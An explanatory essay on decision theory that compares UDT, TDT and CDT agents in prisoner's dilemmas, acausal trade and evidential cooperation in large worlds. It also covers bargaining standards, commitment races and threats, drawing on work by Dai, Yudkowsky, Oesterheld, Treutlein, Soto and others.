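Perhaps no decision theory can remove the defector's advantage. One commenter compared this advantage to what you gain when others wrongly think their choices are linked to yours, or when you alone know that you can cheat safely. Dai replied that nobody has to be wrong, since everyone may know exactly how many CDT agents there are and assign the correct probability to meeting one. UDT agents cooperate because the average result is good, and they accept that some partners will exploit them. The commenter's main point still holds, because a hidden defector would have the same advantage over any agent that cooperated with strangers. But Dai was also concerned with whether a CDT agent has any reason to become more like a UDT agent.

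### Why a defector has no reason to convert

Supporters of UDT often argue that a CDT agent would rewrite itself if it could. Dai's counterargument is that an agent gains nothing from a change it cannot prove. In the population with q at 0.9, for example, a CDT agent that secretly started to follow UDT would lower its average payoff from 2.8 to 1.8.

If agents could prove which theory they followed, UDT agents would cooperate only with proven UDT agents. A defector would then get 1 in every game, while an agent that converted to UDT would average 1.9, getting 2 from other UDT agents and 1 from defectors. The incentive to convert therefore depends on whether others can detect the change. Dai thought a CDT agent would turn itself into something close to TDT if it expected almost everyone to be able to know or guess its program.

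Yudkowsky had conceded that an agent that starts with pure CDT would not turn itself into a full TDT agent, but he did not think this described many real agents. Humans are not pure causal decision theorists, and most feel some pull towards taking one box when the stakes are high enough. It seems silly to them to distinguish between a scan made just before an agent rewrites itself and one made just after, so they might adopt TDT in full. This prediction about human psychology does not prove that every rational agent would do the same, and in making it Yudkowsky concedes Dai's point that an agent's starting theory affects which theory it will choose.

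Dai also considered people who have no firm intuition and must work out which kind of AI to build. Suppose other designers have already settled that 60 percent of all AIs will follow TDT and 35 percent will always defect in the prisoner's dilemma. The undecided designers will build the remaining 5 percent and will all reach the same conclusion. If they build TDT agents, those agents will average 2 × 0.65 = 1.3. If they build defectors, the other TDT agents will still be a majority and will still cooperate, so the defectors will average 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2. The undecided designers should therefore build defectors, even if they take full account of the dependence among their decisions.

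The answer changes if their choice is decisive. If only 48 percent of AIs would otherwise follow TDT, another 5 percent brings the total to 53 percent and makes cooperation worthwhile. The undecided designers' AIs then average 1.06 if they follow TDT, compared with 1 if they defect. Yudkowsky speculated that TDT agents might set their threshold for cooperating so that any sizeable group of defectors would be decisive, but he was unsure whether they could.

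Yudkowsky first defended TDT against Dai's example by limiting what the theory claimed. He had said that TDT agents would have no reason to rewrite themselves in problems where the payoff depends on what an agent decides, but not on the algorithm behind the decision. Omega's game falls outside that class because the other programs respond to how your decision depends on theirs, so two programs that make the same move may be treated differently. A commenter writing 17 years after Dai proposed a different limit, noting that the formal versions of UDT were designed for games in which everyone wants the same outcome, which excludes the prisoner's dilemma. Either limit protects the theory from the counterexample, but accepting the second would also mean giving up the claim that UDT by itself justifies cooperating with a stranger whose interests differ.

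Vanessa Kosoy, who studies how agents learn, offered a different solution in the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. In what she calls infra-Bayesian haggling, each agent begins by demanding its best possible payoff and gradually lowers its demand. When a group of agents has a joint strategy that guarantees what its members are demanding, they settle on it. In a three-player version of the dilemma, identical hagglers all cooperate. If two lower their demands at the same pace and the third is much slower, the two may cooperate while the third defects. If all three lower their demands at very different speeds, they may all defect.

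A CDT agent could therefore become a slow haggler and lose nothing, because it could keep defecting. This would answer Dai's objection that a CDT agent has no reason to adopt the new theory, but it would not remove the defector's advantage. Kosoy had not finished the theory, and she corrected several of her own claims during the discussion. Dai found the account plausible if the mathematics worked out, but wanted to know how an agent should choose the prior that helps determine its pace.

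### A three-player game with visible programs

Defectors can exploit TDT agents even when the agents can see each other's programs. In 2011 a LessWrong contributor described a game in which Omega repeatedly picks three agents at random, erases their memories and shows each of them the others' programs. Each agent then privately cooperates or defects. Cooperating gives each of the other two players 3 children, and defecting gives the agent 2 children of its own. Children inherit their parent's decision theory, and each agent wants only to have as many children as possible.

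Some of the agents follow TDT and the rest are "DefectBots", which always defect, as CDT agents would. A TDT agent cooperates if at least one of the other two also follows TDT:

| Group | Children per TDT agent | Children per DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| Three TDT agents | 6 | — |
| Two TDT agents, one DefectBot | 3 | 8 |
| One TDT agent, two DefectBots | 2 | 2 |
| Three DefectBots | — | 2 |

In a group of two TDT agents and one DefectBot, both TDT agents know which player will exploit them. They still cooperate, because each gets 3 children that way and only 2 if both defect. A TDT agent that can read a DefectBot's program defects against it in a two-player game, but with three players it can't help the other TDT agent without also helping the DefectBot.

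If t is the share of TDT agents in a large population, TDT agents average 2 + 2t + 2t² children and DefectBots average 2 + 6t². The population settles at t = 1/2, where both average 3.5 children instead of the 6 that TDT agents would have on their own. TDT can do much worse with other payoffs. If defecting gives an agent 200 children and cooperating gives each of the others 201, DefectBots end up outnumbering TDT agents by 100 to 1.

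A third type of program, CliqueBot, cooperates only if both of the other players are CliqueBots, so it never helps a DefectBot. It can also exploit a pair of TDT agents. In a population of all three types, CliqueBots eventually crowd out the other two.

Commenters noticed that the TDT agents were not trying to achieve what the tournament rewards. Each agent wants as many children as possible, so it cooperates in the mixed group to have 3 instead of 2. An agent that cared about all its future descendants would also consider that cooperating gives the DefectBot 8 children, which will compete with and exploit later generations. It would defect in the mixed group, leaving itself and the DefectBot with 2 children each. If all TDT agents had this goal, they would drive out the DefectBots and eventually have 6 children each.

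## Cooperation with agents in causally isolated places

In the games described so far, each player's move affects what the other receives, even when neither can see the other's program. Partners in an acausal trade cannot causally affect each other, because they live in separate universes or so far apart in one universe that no signal could pass between them.

Agents in causally isolated places can benefit each other only if they care about what happens in places they will never reach. For example, someone who wants there to be less suffering gains whenever a stranger in another universe reduces it, while someone who only wants to eat ice cream gains nothing from that stranger.

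### How an acausal trade works

An agent can't observe a partner, so it first has to infer that one may exist from theory, such as a cosmology in which the universe is large enough to contain many civilizations. It then has to infer what the partner values and how the partner reasons, perhaps from what evolution tends to produce. Next it looks for something it could do locally that the partner would value highly and that would require little sacrifice of its own goals. Finally, it considers whether choosing to do this makes the partner's matching choice more likely. If not, the agent would help the partner without gaining anything by it.

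Suppose Ada and Ben live in separate universes. Ada wants there to be as much art as possible, Ben wants as little suffering as possible, and each cares about both universes. Each has 100 units of resources, and the value of spending on either goal in a universe is the square root of the amount spent there. If Ada spends everything on art, she produces 10 units of value by her own standards. If she splits her resources equally, she produces about 7 by her standards and 7 by Ben's. Ben has the same options, which gives these totals, with Ada's first:

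| | Ben compromises | Ben serves himself |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada compromises** | 14, 14 | 7, 17 |
| **Ada serves herself** | 17, 7 | 10, 10 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If Ada compromises, she loses 3 units in her own universe. If compromising also raises by r the probability that Ben compromises, she gains an expected 7r units in his. She should compromise if 7r > 3, or r is above about 43 percent. If she isn't sure that Ben exists, she has to multiply r by the probability that he does. If that probability is 60 percent, r would have to be above 71 percent. If it is less than 43 percent, an equal split leaves her worse off in expectation even if their choices would match perfectly.

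Ada could also give away less than half. Suppose each gives the other's existence the same probability, and they would choose the same share if both exist. The best share, and the expected gain over spending everything on oneself, are then:

| Probability that the partner exists | Best share to give away | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 4.1 |
| 50% | 20% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.05 |

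Lowering the probability from 100 to 50 percent cuts the gains from trade by more than two thirds, because each agent gives less and is also less likely to get anything back. Armstrong (2017) called this a "double decrease" in *Acausal trade*. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) finds the same pattern in a formal model with square-root returns. If returns are logarithmic, so that extra resources lose value faster, the gains shrink more slowly as the probability falls.

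### When a coin decided which agent exists

In Treutlein's model, agents take account of their own situation before judging how likely each kind of partner is, so a kind they assign zero probability cannot benefit them. Under UDT, such a partner can still benefit them because they choose their policy using their prior probabilities.

Suppose a fair coin decided whether Ada's universe or Ben's would ever exist. Ada finds that hers does, so she knows that there is no Ben. If she updates, she compares 10 for serving herself with 7 for compromising, and serves herself. EDT gives her no reason to do otherwise, because her choice can't be evidence about what Ben is doing if he doesn't exist. By the prior, assuming that Ben would have made the same choice, the comparison comes out the other way:

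| Policy | Value to Ada if only she exists | Value to Ada if only Ben exists | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever exists compromises | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Whoever exists serves itself | 10 | 0 | 5 |

An updateless Ada therefore spends half of her resources on reducing suffering, for the sake of someone who never existed. With full dependence, this is the better policy as long as the prior probability that she would exist was below 70 percent.

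When the dependence is only partial and the coin is fair, Ada should compromise if r is above 43 percent, the same threshold as when both agents certainly exist. The coin halves both the expected benefit and the expected loss, since she gives something up only in the world where she exists. By contrast, when she doubted whether Ben existed alongside her, her doubt reduced only the expected benefit.

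Ada's case has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, where the agent gives up money in the world she sees for a gain in a world she knows is not actual. But in the mugging, the agent herself would have received the money, and the problem stipulates a reliable predictor who connects the two worlds. Ada's gain is more art in a world without her, and with no predictor, the only connection between the worlds is that Ben would have reasoned as she does. Someone could therefore pay Omega and still refuse to compromise here.

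The compromise also requires more assumptions than the mugging. Ada must care about what would have happened in a universe that she knows doesn't exist. Ben would have had to be able to work out that someone like her might have existed and wanted art. He would also have had to be updateless and use a similar prior, or he would have kept everything for himself. Because "I am Ada" and "I am Ben" are different inputs, the two must choose a whole policy, as in UDT1.1, for their acts to depend on each other.

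The title of Armstrong's post on this kind of deal describes it as "selling non-existence insurance too late". Before the toss, Ada would gladly have insured her values against the chance that she wouldn't exist. After it, she is giving something up for insurance she knows she didn't need. By the same reasoning, if she owes something to Ben, she may also owe something to every other agent who might have existed in her place, in proportion to that agent's prior probability.

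If the coin flip is a quantum event and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, both outcomes occur in different branches, so both agents exist. An agent who updates but cares about both branches then has the same reason to compromise as one who doesn't update.

### Oesterheld's argument

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) makes the most detailed case that people should act on this kind of reasoning. It begins with a version of Hofstadter's twenty-player game in which the players know they think alike, so if one cooperates, the others are more likely to cooperate too.

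According to Oesterheld, this reasoning rarely matters on Earth, because people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide, and they can reward or punish each other later. But the universe is probably vast, and some of its inhabitants will think about such problems much as we do. We can't observe or influence them, so our own choices may be some of the best evidence we have about theirs.

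Suppose you care only about reducing suffering and have already eliminated most of it nearby. You can either gain 1 more unit by your own standards or found a happy society that makes art and does science, which would produce 100 units for other values. Elsewhere, an art lover is surrounded by plenty of art and a great deal of suffering that she could easily relieve. If your choices are linked, you will both do better by promoting each other's values.

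Oesterheld's example calculation imagines n agents with different values whose choices match perfectly. Each can produce an amount b_u for its own values, or an amount b_other for each of k others picked at random from the group. If all of them help, each agent has a k/n chance of benefiting from any one of the n helpers, so it expects

n × (k/n) × b_other = k × b_other.

Helping is therefore better if k × b_other > b_u. If each agent can help only one other, it should give its own values no priority, so it should give up 10 units for itself to produce 11 for a stranger.

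That conclusion depends on the two agents' choices matching perfectly. When they match less reliably, Oesterheld replaces the condition with b_other > b_u / r, where r is again the amount by which one's own cooperation raises the probability of the other's. If the two agents make the same choice 80 percent of the time, whether that choice is to cooperate or not, r is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and helping has to produce more than about 1.67 times what the helper gives up.

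Oesterheld recommends a compromise in which every cooperator maximizes the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' utilities in its own part of the universe. The weights should give everyone the same expected gain. An agent that gave its own values extra weight would pass up chances to help others slightly more than it could help itself. Agents linked to it would do the same, so all of them would lose. As a rough rule, if a resource is only mildly useful to an agent but very valuable to another widely held set of values, the agent should use it for those values.

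Researchers now call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). The *Overview* by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research institute, lists work on ECL, some of it done at CLR. ECL is not currently one of CLR's research priorities.

Oesterheld reserves the term "acausal trade" for a narrower method, in which each agent models the other and cooperates only if it predicts that the other will. Barasz and colleagues' FairBot works similarly, but it can read its partner's code. Isolated agents would have to deduce each other's programs from theory alone, and Treutlein thinks that probably only superhuman AI could do this. Agents that rely on being similar don't need such detailed models. Treutlein doubts that the two methods differ in principle, since an agent that asks what a similar but not identical mind would do has to consider how that mind is trying to predict it.

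### How much evidential decision theory can support without updatelessness

EDT is enough for the basic argument. A person on Earth can update on everything she has observed and still not know what distant civilizations will do, so her own choice remains evidence about theirs. An agent needs to be updateless only if it might learn something that removes its reason to cooperate.

In Oesterheld's donation ladder, each player on a long list can keep $2 or give $5 to the next player. Nobody can repay the player who helped them. If the players don't know their positions, each probably has a predecessor who is reasoning the same way, so EDT recommends giving. If they do know, player 1 keeps the $2 because it has no predecessor. Player 2 can foresee this and does the same, and so on down the list. With 100 players, a policy of giving is worth an average of $4.95, so an updateless player gives even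 in position 1. Real civilizations might form such a chain if the more advanced can help the less advanced but get nothing in return.

An agent might also learn that the compromise favours someone else. In another of Oesterheld's examples, two agents whose choices match will each control a cake machine tomorrow. One values a strawberry cake at 2 units and a vanilla cake at 1, and the other has the opposite taste. Both machines will make the same flavour, with each flavour equally likely, but nobody yet knows which. Each agent will be able to send one cake to itself or 1.2 cakes to the other. If both send their cake to whoever prefers the flavour, that agent gets 2.2 cakes, worth 4.4 units, and the other gets nothing. Before the flavour is known, each agent expects 2.2 units from this arrangement, compared with 1.5 if each sends cake only to itself.

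If the machine turns out to make vanilla, the strawberry lover can get 1 unit by serving itself and nothing by keeping to the plan. An EDT agent who had not committed to the plan would want to replace it, while an updateless agent would keep to it. Oesterheld doubts that such news would often change the best compromise in practice, because nobody is likely to learn enough about the whole universe.

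*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of answers to common objections, suggests that distant superintelligences might already know what we have done. Their choices would then no longer be evidence to them about ours, but updatelessness might restore their reason to cooperate.

Treutlein uses EDT throughout but assumes that agents can commit to a compromise and won't revise it after learning more about their situation. This assumption serves much of the same purpose as updatelessness.

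Causal decision theorists can accept only a limited version of the argument, because a CDT agent has reason to commit to cooperating only with copies made after the commitment. If the many-worlds interpretation is correct, near copies appear constantly as the universe branches, so Oesterheld thinks even CDT supports some cooperation between branches. CDT still gives no reason to cooperate with civilizations that already exist elsewhere.

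### Do such partners exist?

The evidence for civilizations beyond our reach is indirect and comes from physics. Oesterheld cites the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who wrote in 2003 that space is infinite in the simplest and most popular cosmological model. In informal polls, between 10 and 50 percent of physicists accepted the many-worlds interpretation. Oesterheld argues that even if the probability of a large universe is 50 percent, that possibility should dominate our decisions, because our choices would be linked to so many more outcomes there. This argument doesn't work for someone who wants to raise the *average* welfare of everyone who exists, since she might have more influence in a small universe.

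An infinite universe also makes it hard to compare total gains. If infinitely many copies of you each gain $1, the total is infinite, and it is no larger if each gains $2. Cooperating and defecting would then look equally good. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* argues that every theory that adds up value across the universe has this problem, and that several proposed solutions would still rank each copy gaining $2 above each gaining $1. None of these solutions is fully satisfactory.

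Even if other civilizations exist, few of them may reason in the required way. Dai made this estimate when he expected an AI to defect against an alien AI.

Experiments on people provide only weak evidence on this point. Oesterheld cites a study of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in which 97 percent of players defected when told that the other had defected, and 84 percent when told that the other had cooperated. Only 63 percent defected when they didn't know. We would expect this if some people treat their own choice as evidence about the other player's, because knowing the other's move removes that reason to cooperate. But the usual explanation is that the players were irrational, and Oesterheld leans towards the view that people have no strong intuitions of this kind.

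Dai's estimate would be decisive in a single meeting, but it matters less in a very large universe. Suppose there are a million universes with one agent in each. Half of the agents share Ada's values and half share Ben's, but only one in 10,000 makes its choice as Ada does. The rest always serve themselves. If Ada met one of these agents at random, she would lose 3 units by compromising, for almost no expected return. But across all the universes, about 50 agents who share her values and 50 who share Ben's choose as she does. If they all compromise, Ada and the 50 who share her values produce 153 fewer units for those values, while the 50 who share Ben's produce 350 more, a net gain of 197 units for Ada's values. The agents who always serve themselves don't affect this result, because they act the same way whether or not she compromises.

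### Would an agent's choice be linked to those of agents with other values?

In that calculation, Ada's choice is linked to equal numbers of agents with each set of values. If it were linked only to near copies of herself, they would presumably want art too, and she would gain nothing by trading with them.

Oesterheld replies that theories such as EDT tell agents how to pursue whatever goals they have, so agents with very different values can reason alike. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik, for example, have very different values but agree that non-causal considerations matter in decision theory. Oesterheld also argues that many weak links are enough. If your cooperation raises the probability that each of a billion agents cooperates by 1 percentage point, you can expect 10 million more cooperators.

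But large numbers don't fully answer this objection, because Ada's choice may also be linked to many more agents who share her values. Treutlein's condition for gains from trade counts both groups. It compares what an agent's values gain when other types cooperate with what they lose when agents of its own type compromise. Suppose Ada's choice is linked to 50 other agents with her values, but to only 10 with Ben's. If she compromises, her values lose 153 units and gain 70. For the gain to exceed the loss, her choice would have to be linked to at least 22 agents with Ben's values. Multiplying the number of universes by a thousand would multiply both the loss and the gain by about a thousand, so the loss would still be larger.

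DiGiovanni (2025) presses this point in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* and sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly have much stronger links with those who share their values. Oesterheld accepts that values and ways of deciding may go together to some extent, but thinks this is very unlikely to make much difference. The case for compromising depends on how often the two vary independently, and showing that they can doesn't establish how often they do.

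Some readers suspect that the argument is a form of "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff overrides ordinary judgment. Oesterheld compares the situation to drawing from a box of a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. The box almost certainly contains many blue balls. Similarly, if you have a small, independent chance of being linked to each of many agents, you are very likely linked to some of them. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* concedes that this reasoning fails if the chances are not independent, so that you are probably linked to nobody but might be linked to everyone, but considers that unlikely unless you are already very confident in CDT.

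If Kollin is right about near copies, weak links give a reason to cooperate only if an agent conditions on its own choices, not if it reasons with logical counterfactuals.

Links might be negative, so that cooperating makes some distant agents less likely to cooperate. Oesterheld asks how you would react to learning that a randomly chosen agent had cooperated. You would probably raise your estimate of how many others do, which suggests that links are mostly positive. Evolution also seems unlikely to produce minds that work out what similar minds would do and then do the opposite.

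Negative links also have a mathematical limit. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing. More generally, if cooperating counts as 1 and defecting as 0, the average covariance between pairs in a group of n agents can't be lower than −1/(4(n − 1)) but can be as high as 1/4. In a group of 101, an average agent's covariances with the other 100 therefore add up to between −0.25 and 25. A large population can't have strong negative links throughout, although a particular agent could still be an exception.

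### Ignorance of what distant agents want

Oesterheld lists five conditions for a useful partner. It must care about the state of the world, not only its own experiences or actions, and about parts of the universe where other cooperators live. Others must be able to work out its values, since they can't help it without some idea of what would count as help. They must also have the power to promote those values, and the resulting exchange must leave everyone better off. A species that cares only about its own members fails these conditions if its members could not exist under our laws of physics. Two monarchs with a fixed supply of steel also fail them if one wants paperclips and the other wants staples, because steel used for one can't be used for the other.

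Critics can object that we will never know enough about alien values to act on them. Oesterheld answers that we don't know how common our own values are either. People on Earth disagree widely about values, so nobody has much reason to assume that their own are the most common in the universe. Ignorance also doesn't rule out acts that would help many sets of values at once, such as ensuring that future AIs, which may understand distant agents better than we do, take those agents' values into account.

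Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile, so that a future designed without one small part of them, such as our dislike of repetition, might be nearly worthless to us. If alien values are also fragile, a rough guess at them might help nobody. Oesterheld thinks even a rough guess could do some good, and that a slightly wrong guess might benefit a different group of cooperators. That depends on whether agents' values lie close together or form small clusters with large gaps between them, which nobody knows.

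Even agents who know each other's values may face such different options that it is unclear which of their actions correspond. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggests that they could all make the same general commitment to benefit the combined values of the agents they cooperate with. Each would then carry it out as its own circumstances allowed.

A commenter on that page doubted that this would work for people. Someone might make the commitment today and years later have a chance to help other values to the detriment of her own. Her choice then is evidence about what others do in similar concrete situations. It may be little evidence of whether agents in her position today make the general commitment, because by then she knows what she committed to. An ideal UDT agent doesn't face this difficulty because it acts in each concrete situation by applying one general policy, but a person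 who has only resolved to be cooperative may not choose that way later.

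## Which bargain to cooperate on

Ada and Ben had equal resources and mirror-image goals, so it was natural for each to give the other the same share. Most pairs of agents are less evenly matched, so they may both want to cooperate but disagree about the terms.

### Many efficient outcomes

An outcome is efficient if neither player could do better without the other doing worse. Mutual cooperation is efficient in the prisoner's dilemma, but Nesov pointed out during the 2009 exchange between Dai and Yudkowsky that it isn't the only efficient outcome if players can randomize. One player can cooperate for certain while the other defects with probability d. With the standard payoffs, the first then gets 2 − 2d on average and the second gets 2 + d. Both do better than the 1 they would get from mutual defection if d is below one half. For example, if d is 0.4, they get 1.2 and 2.4. Nesov did not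 know how to solve this bargaining problem and saw no good reason to expect the answer to be pure cooperation.

Exact copies do have such a reason. Before they consult their player numbers, a policy under which one of them sometimes defects is worth (4 − d)/2, so they should set d to zero. Strangers might also settle on mutual cooperation, because it is the only efficient outcome that treats them alike. But that depends on the symmetry of the game. Suppose mutual defection pays player 1 1.8 instead of 1, and nothing else changes. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but player 1 now has little to lose if cooperation fails, and could use this to argue for better terms. Several standards of fairness are available:

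| Standard | How often player 1 defects | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Never | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 15% | 2.15 | 1.70 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 19% | 2.19 | 1.62 |
| Equal gains | 27% | 2.27 | 1.47 |

The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two players' gains over mutual defection. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most it could gain without making the other worse off than under mutual defection. The other two standards require a common scale for the players' utilities, which decision theory does not supply.

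Under UDT, each player ranks policies by its own utility function, so UDT does not determine which of these rows the players should settle on. Player 2 cooperates with certainty in every row. If player 1 expected player 2 to accept whatever player 1 considers fair, player 1 could defect almost half the time and leave player 2 with an expected payoff barely above 1. Player 2 therefore needs a limit on how much defection it will accept, and cooperation fails if the amount player 1 considers fair exceeds that limit.

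### The demand game

Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game, which they credit to Vladimir Slepnev, in which two players only have to decide how to divide a sum. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise both get nothing. Eleven pairs of numbers add up to exactly 10, all of them efficient.

One player is a human and the other is a UDT agent that can simulate him completely. The human doesn't know how UDT works, but has heard that such agents are excellent predictors. He reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, so he writes 9. The agent simulates him and sees that he will write 9. It would get nothing if it wrote any number above 1, so it writes 1.

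Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor loses. The human gains an advantage because he does not model his opponent in detail. He writes 9 because of a general belief about UDT agents, and he would do so whatever number this agent wrote, so the agent treats his 9 as fixed. If he had worked out the agent's policy and responded to it, the agent could have made him write 1 by having a policy of always writing 9. Two exact copies with the same input would avoid this problem because they must write the same number, and 5 is the highest number that pays.

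### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that care only about the consequences of their choices from now on, not about how they came to face those choices. Such agents give in to credible threats, and they make threats when they expect others to give in, so whoever commits first has a large advantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash.

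The race does not require communication, because "first" refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, not to clock time. The human in the demand game never announced his 9; the other agent learned it by simulating him. An agent that deduces from theory alone that a partner in another universe will demand 9 is in the same position. Each agent therefore has a reason to fix its own demand before thinking about the other's. Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists this extension of the race into "logical time" as an open problem.

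Suppose an agent in the demand game believes that 60 percent of its possible partners would work out its demand and take what is left, while the other 40 percent insist on 5. Demanding 9 yields an average of 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, and demanding 5 yields 5. If two agents with this belief meet, both demand 9 and get nothing, although each chose the best policy given its prior. They would have avoided this if they had recognized that they were reasoning alike.

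Agents that want a fair bargain can also end up in conflict if they define fairness differently. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs commit early to punishing anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They meet years later and go to war. In the uneven prisoner's dilemma above, the two standards differ only in whether player 1 should defect 15 or 19 percent of the time.

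Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who foresee this problem may commit while they still know too little, because each benefits individually from committing sooner, even though all would benefit if everyone thought for longer. He is not certain that the problem is serious, but he once resolved to be updateless from then on and was later glad that he had been unable to bind himself.

### Why refusing to update does not end the race

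An agent that follows UDT can think for as long as it likes, then do what it would have wanted to commit to at the start. This may seem to make early commitments unnecessary, but Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that it only moves the conflict into the choice of policy.

An agent whose action depends on what it learns about its opponent can avoid a crash, but the opponent may exploit this. If you swerve whenever the other driver goes straight, a driver who knows this will go straight. If you ignore what the other driver does, nobody can manipulate you in this way, but you may crash. Learning everything first and then deciding which information to use doesn't escape the dilemma, because either that decision depends on what you learned, which others can exploit, or you are ignoring the information, as a fully updateless agent would. According to Soto, no rule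 can settle which information to act on for every possible prior. Agents with different priors will settle it differently, and their policies may clash.

DiGiovanni (2023) reaches a similar conclusion in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. If two updateless agents each refuse to let their demands depend on the other's, they are again playing a simultaneous game of Chicken. Each will go straight if its prior makes it confident enough that the other will swerve.

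Yudkowsky objected to Soto's description of updateless agents as afraid of information. He wrote that an updateless agent can learn anything safely because it responds to each discovery as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and restated the problem as whether to let one's *action* depend on the information. This answers the objection, and the argument still holds, since the UDT agent in the demand game is harmed by the human's expectation that it will act on its knowledge of the 9, not by the knowledge itself.

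Another reader suggested that agents should update on the results of their own calculations but not on their observations, so that they would have no reason to stop thinking early. The reader was willing to accept that such agents would refuse to pay in the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of pi. Soto answered that an agent has good reason to follow this rule only if it is confident that others will too, because an agent that committed itself before doing the calculations might exploit those that did them first.

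Greater intelligence may not help agents agree on a bargain either. Soto compares bargaining to playing Go against a copy of yourself, which does not get easier as you improve. Smarter agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a larger share. One commenter concluded that games with several players cannot be reduced to problems for a single decision-maker. Soto agreed that there is a fundamental obstacle but thought practical measures might make it much less important.

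*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) was more optimistic. It first argued that an agent can easily resist influence by not simulating its opponent until it has committed. Its author found a potentially fatal flaw in this argument and then claimed only that, if two commitments conflict only slightly, the proposed method might still prevent the conflict from escalating into disaster.

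### Revising a commitment

An agent that commits early may not have thought of every relevant possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose that when such an agent thinks of a new possibility, it should work out what its prior should have been and follow the policy that is best under this revised prior. A "closed-minded" agent would keep to its original plan.

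A game of Chicken between Alice and a driver who predicts her policy illustrates the idea. Alice gets 0 if he swerves and she goes straight, −1 if she swerves and he goes straight, and −10 if they crash. A normal driver swerves if he foresees that Alice will go straight whatever he does, so that is her best policy against him. But some drivers are "crazy" and always go straight. If the prior probability of meeting one is p, always going straight is worth −10p. Swerving whenever the driver goes straight is worth −1, so it is the better policy if p is above 10 percent.

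Suppose Alice had never thought of crazy predictors until she saw one driving straight at her. If she is closed-minded, she crashes. If she is open-minded and decides that she should have put p at 20 percent, she compares −2 with −1 and swerves. But a normal predictor can foresee this. He goes straight to make her think of crazy predictors, and she swerves, so she gets −1 against an opponent who would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

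Macé and colleagues also define a version that refuses to revise its policy if doing so would make the agent exploitable. They show that no version can always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that looks best under the revised prior. They prefer to follow the revised prior and accept some exploitation. A reader objected in the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness* that revocable commitments give up value. Macé and colleagues replied that the agent loses no *expected* value under the prior it now thinks it should have had. One of the proposal's originators wrote in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that an agent might also revise its prior after reflecting on the principles for choosing one.

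These revisions can correct a commitment made in ignorance, such as insisting on the Nash solution only because the agent had never heard of the alternatives. But DiGiovanni points out that agents who understand all the alternatives still have a reason to keep their demands from depending on each other's. Open-mindedness also gives them no reason to settle on the same solution.

### Threats

Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that has grown rich by trading shares. A researcher who has a copy of its code can release a computer virus that will cost the program and the researcher at least $150 million each, unless the program pays the researcher $100 million within a day. The risk-averse researcher will release the virus only if the code shows that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, a program that follows CDT pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million.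 The researcher foresees this and so releases the virus. If the program's policy is to refuse, the researcher doesn't release it.

An updateless version of CDT refuses too, if the researcher reads the program's current code. In a variant called retro blackmail, the researcher reads an old copy, and the program can rewrite itself afterwards. Updateless CDT then recommends paying, because nothing the program does now can causally affect how the old copy reasons. A UDT agent refuses, because it treats its own decision and the old copy's as outputs of the same computation. An agent therefore has to take logical dependence into account, as well as being updateless, to resist this kind of threat.

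As with Schwarz's blackmailer, refusing is the better policy only if it makes threats sufficiently less likely. With these losses, the researcher would have to threaten refusers less than two thirds as often as payers. Refusing achieves nothing against a threatener who ignores the target's policy, just as it achieves nothing against a falling rock. Threateners therefore have a reason to become unresponsive to their targets' policies.

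Suppose the researcher reasons as the program does and adopts a policy of releasing the virus whatever the program would do. Refusing then doesn't prevent the threat, so the program's best policy is to pay. If the program has already committed to refusing without considering this researcher, both lose $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein's example avoids this outcome only because they stipulate that the researcher is cautious.

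A commenter on Soto's post described the same deadlock in Chicken. If you swerve for drivers who never swerve, others have a reason to become such drivers. But if you refuse to swerve for them, you are one yourself, and you crash when you meet another.

Another commenter suggested refusing just often enough to make bullying unprofitable. If the program pays 59 percent of the time, the researcher can expect to lose $2.5 million (0.59 × $100 million gained minus 0.41 × $150 million lost). This is safer than always refusing and still deters a researcher who responds to incentives. But Soto asked why an agent should go straight after learning that the other driver certainly will. The other side might also have a policy of punishing anyone who resists.

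### A standard that nobody can negotiate

Agents with the same goal can still fail to coordinate if they break ties differently. The numbered copies in Dai's game avoided this only because they shared a program. Soares and Fallenstein's formal UDT agent breaks ties by returning the first policy in a fixed order when it cannot prove what any policy would lead to, but another designer might have ordered the policies differently.

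The difficulty is worse when the players have different interests. Suppose that if they choose different letters, the one who chooses A gets $20 and the one who chooses B gets $10. If they choose the same letter, both get nothing. If each player favours the policy that gives it $20, both choose A and get nothing. They need a rule that both will follow even though it favours one of them, such as the shared tie-break in the volunteer's dilemma.

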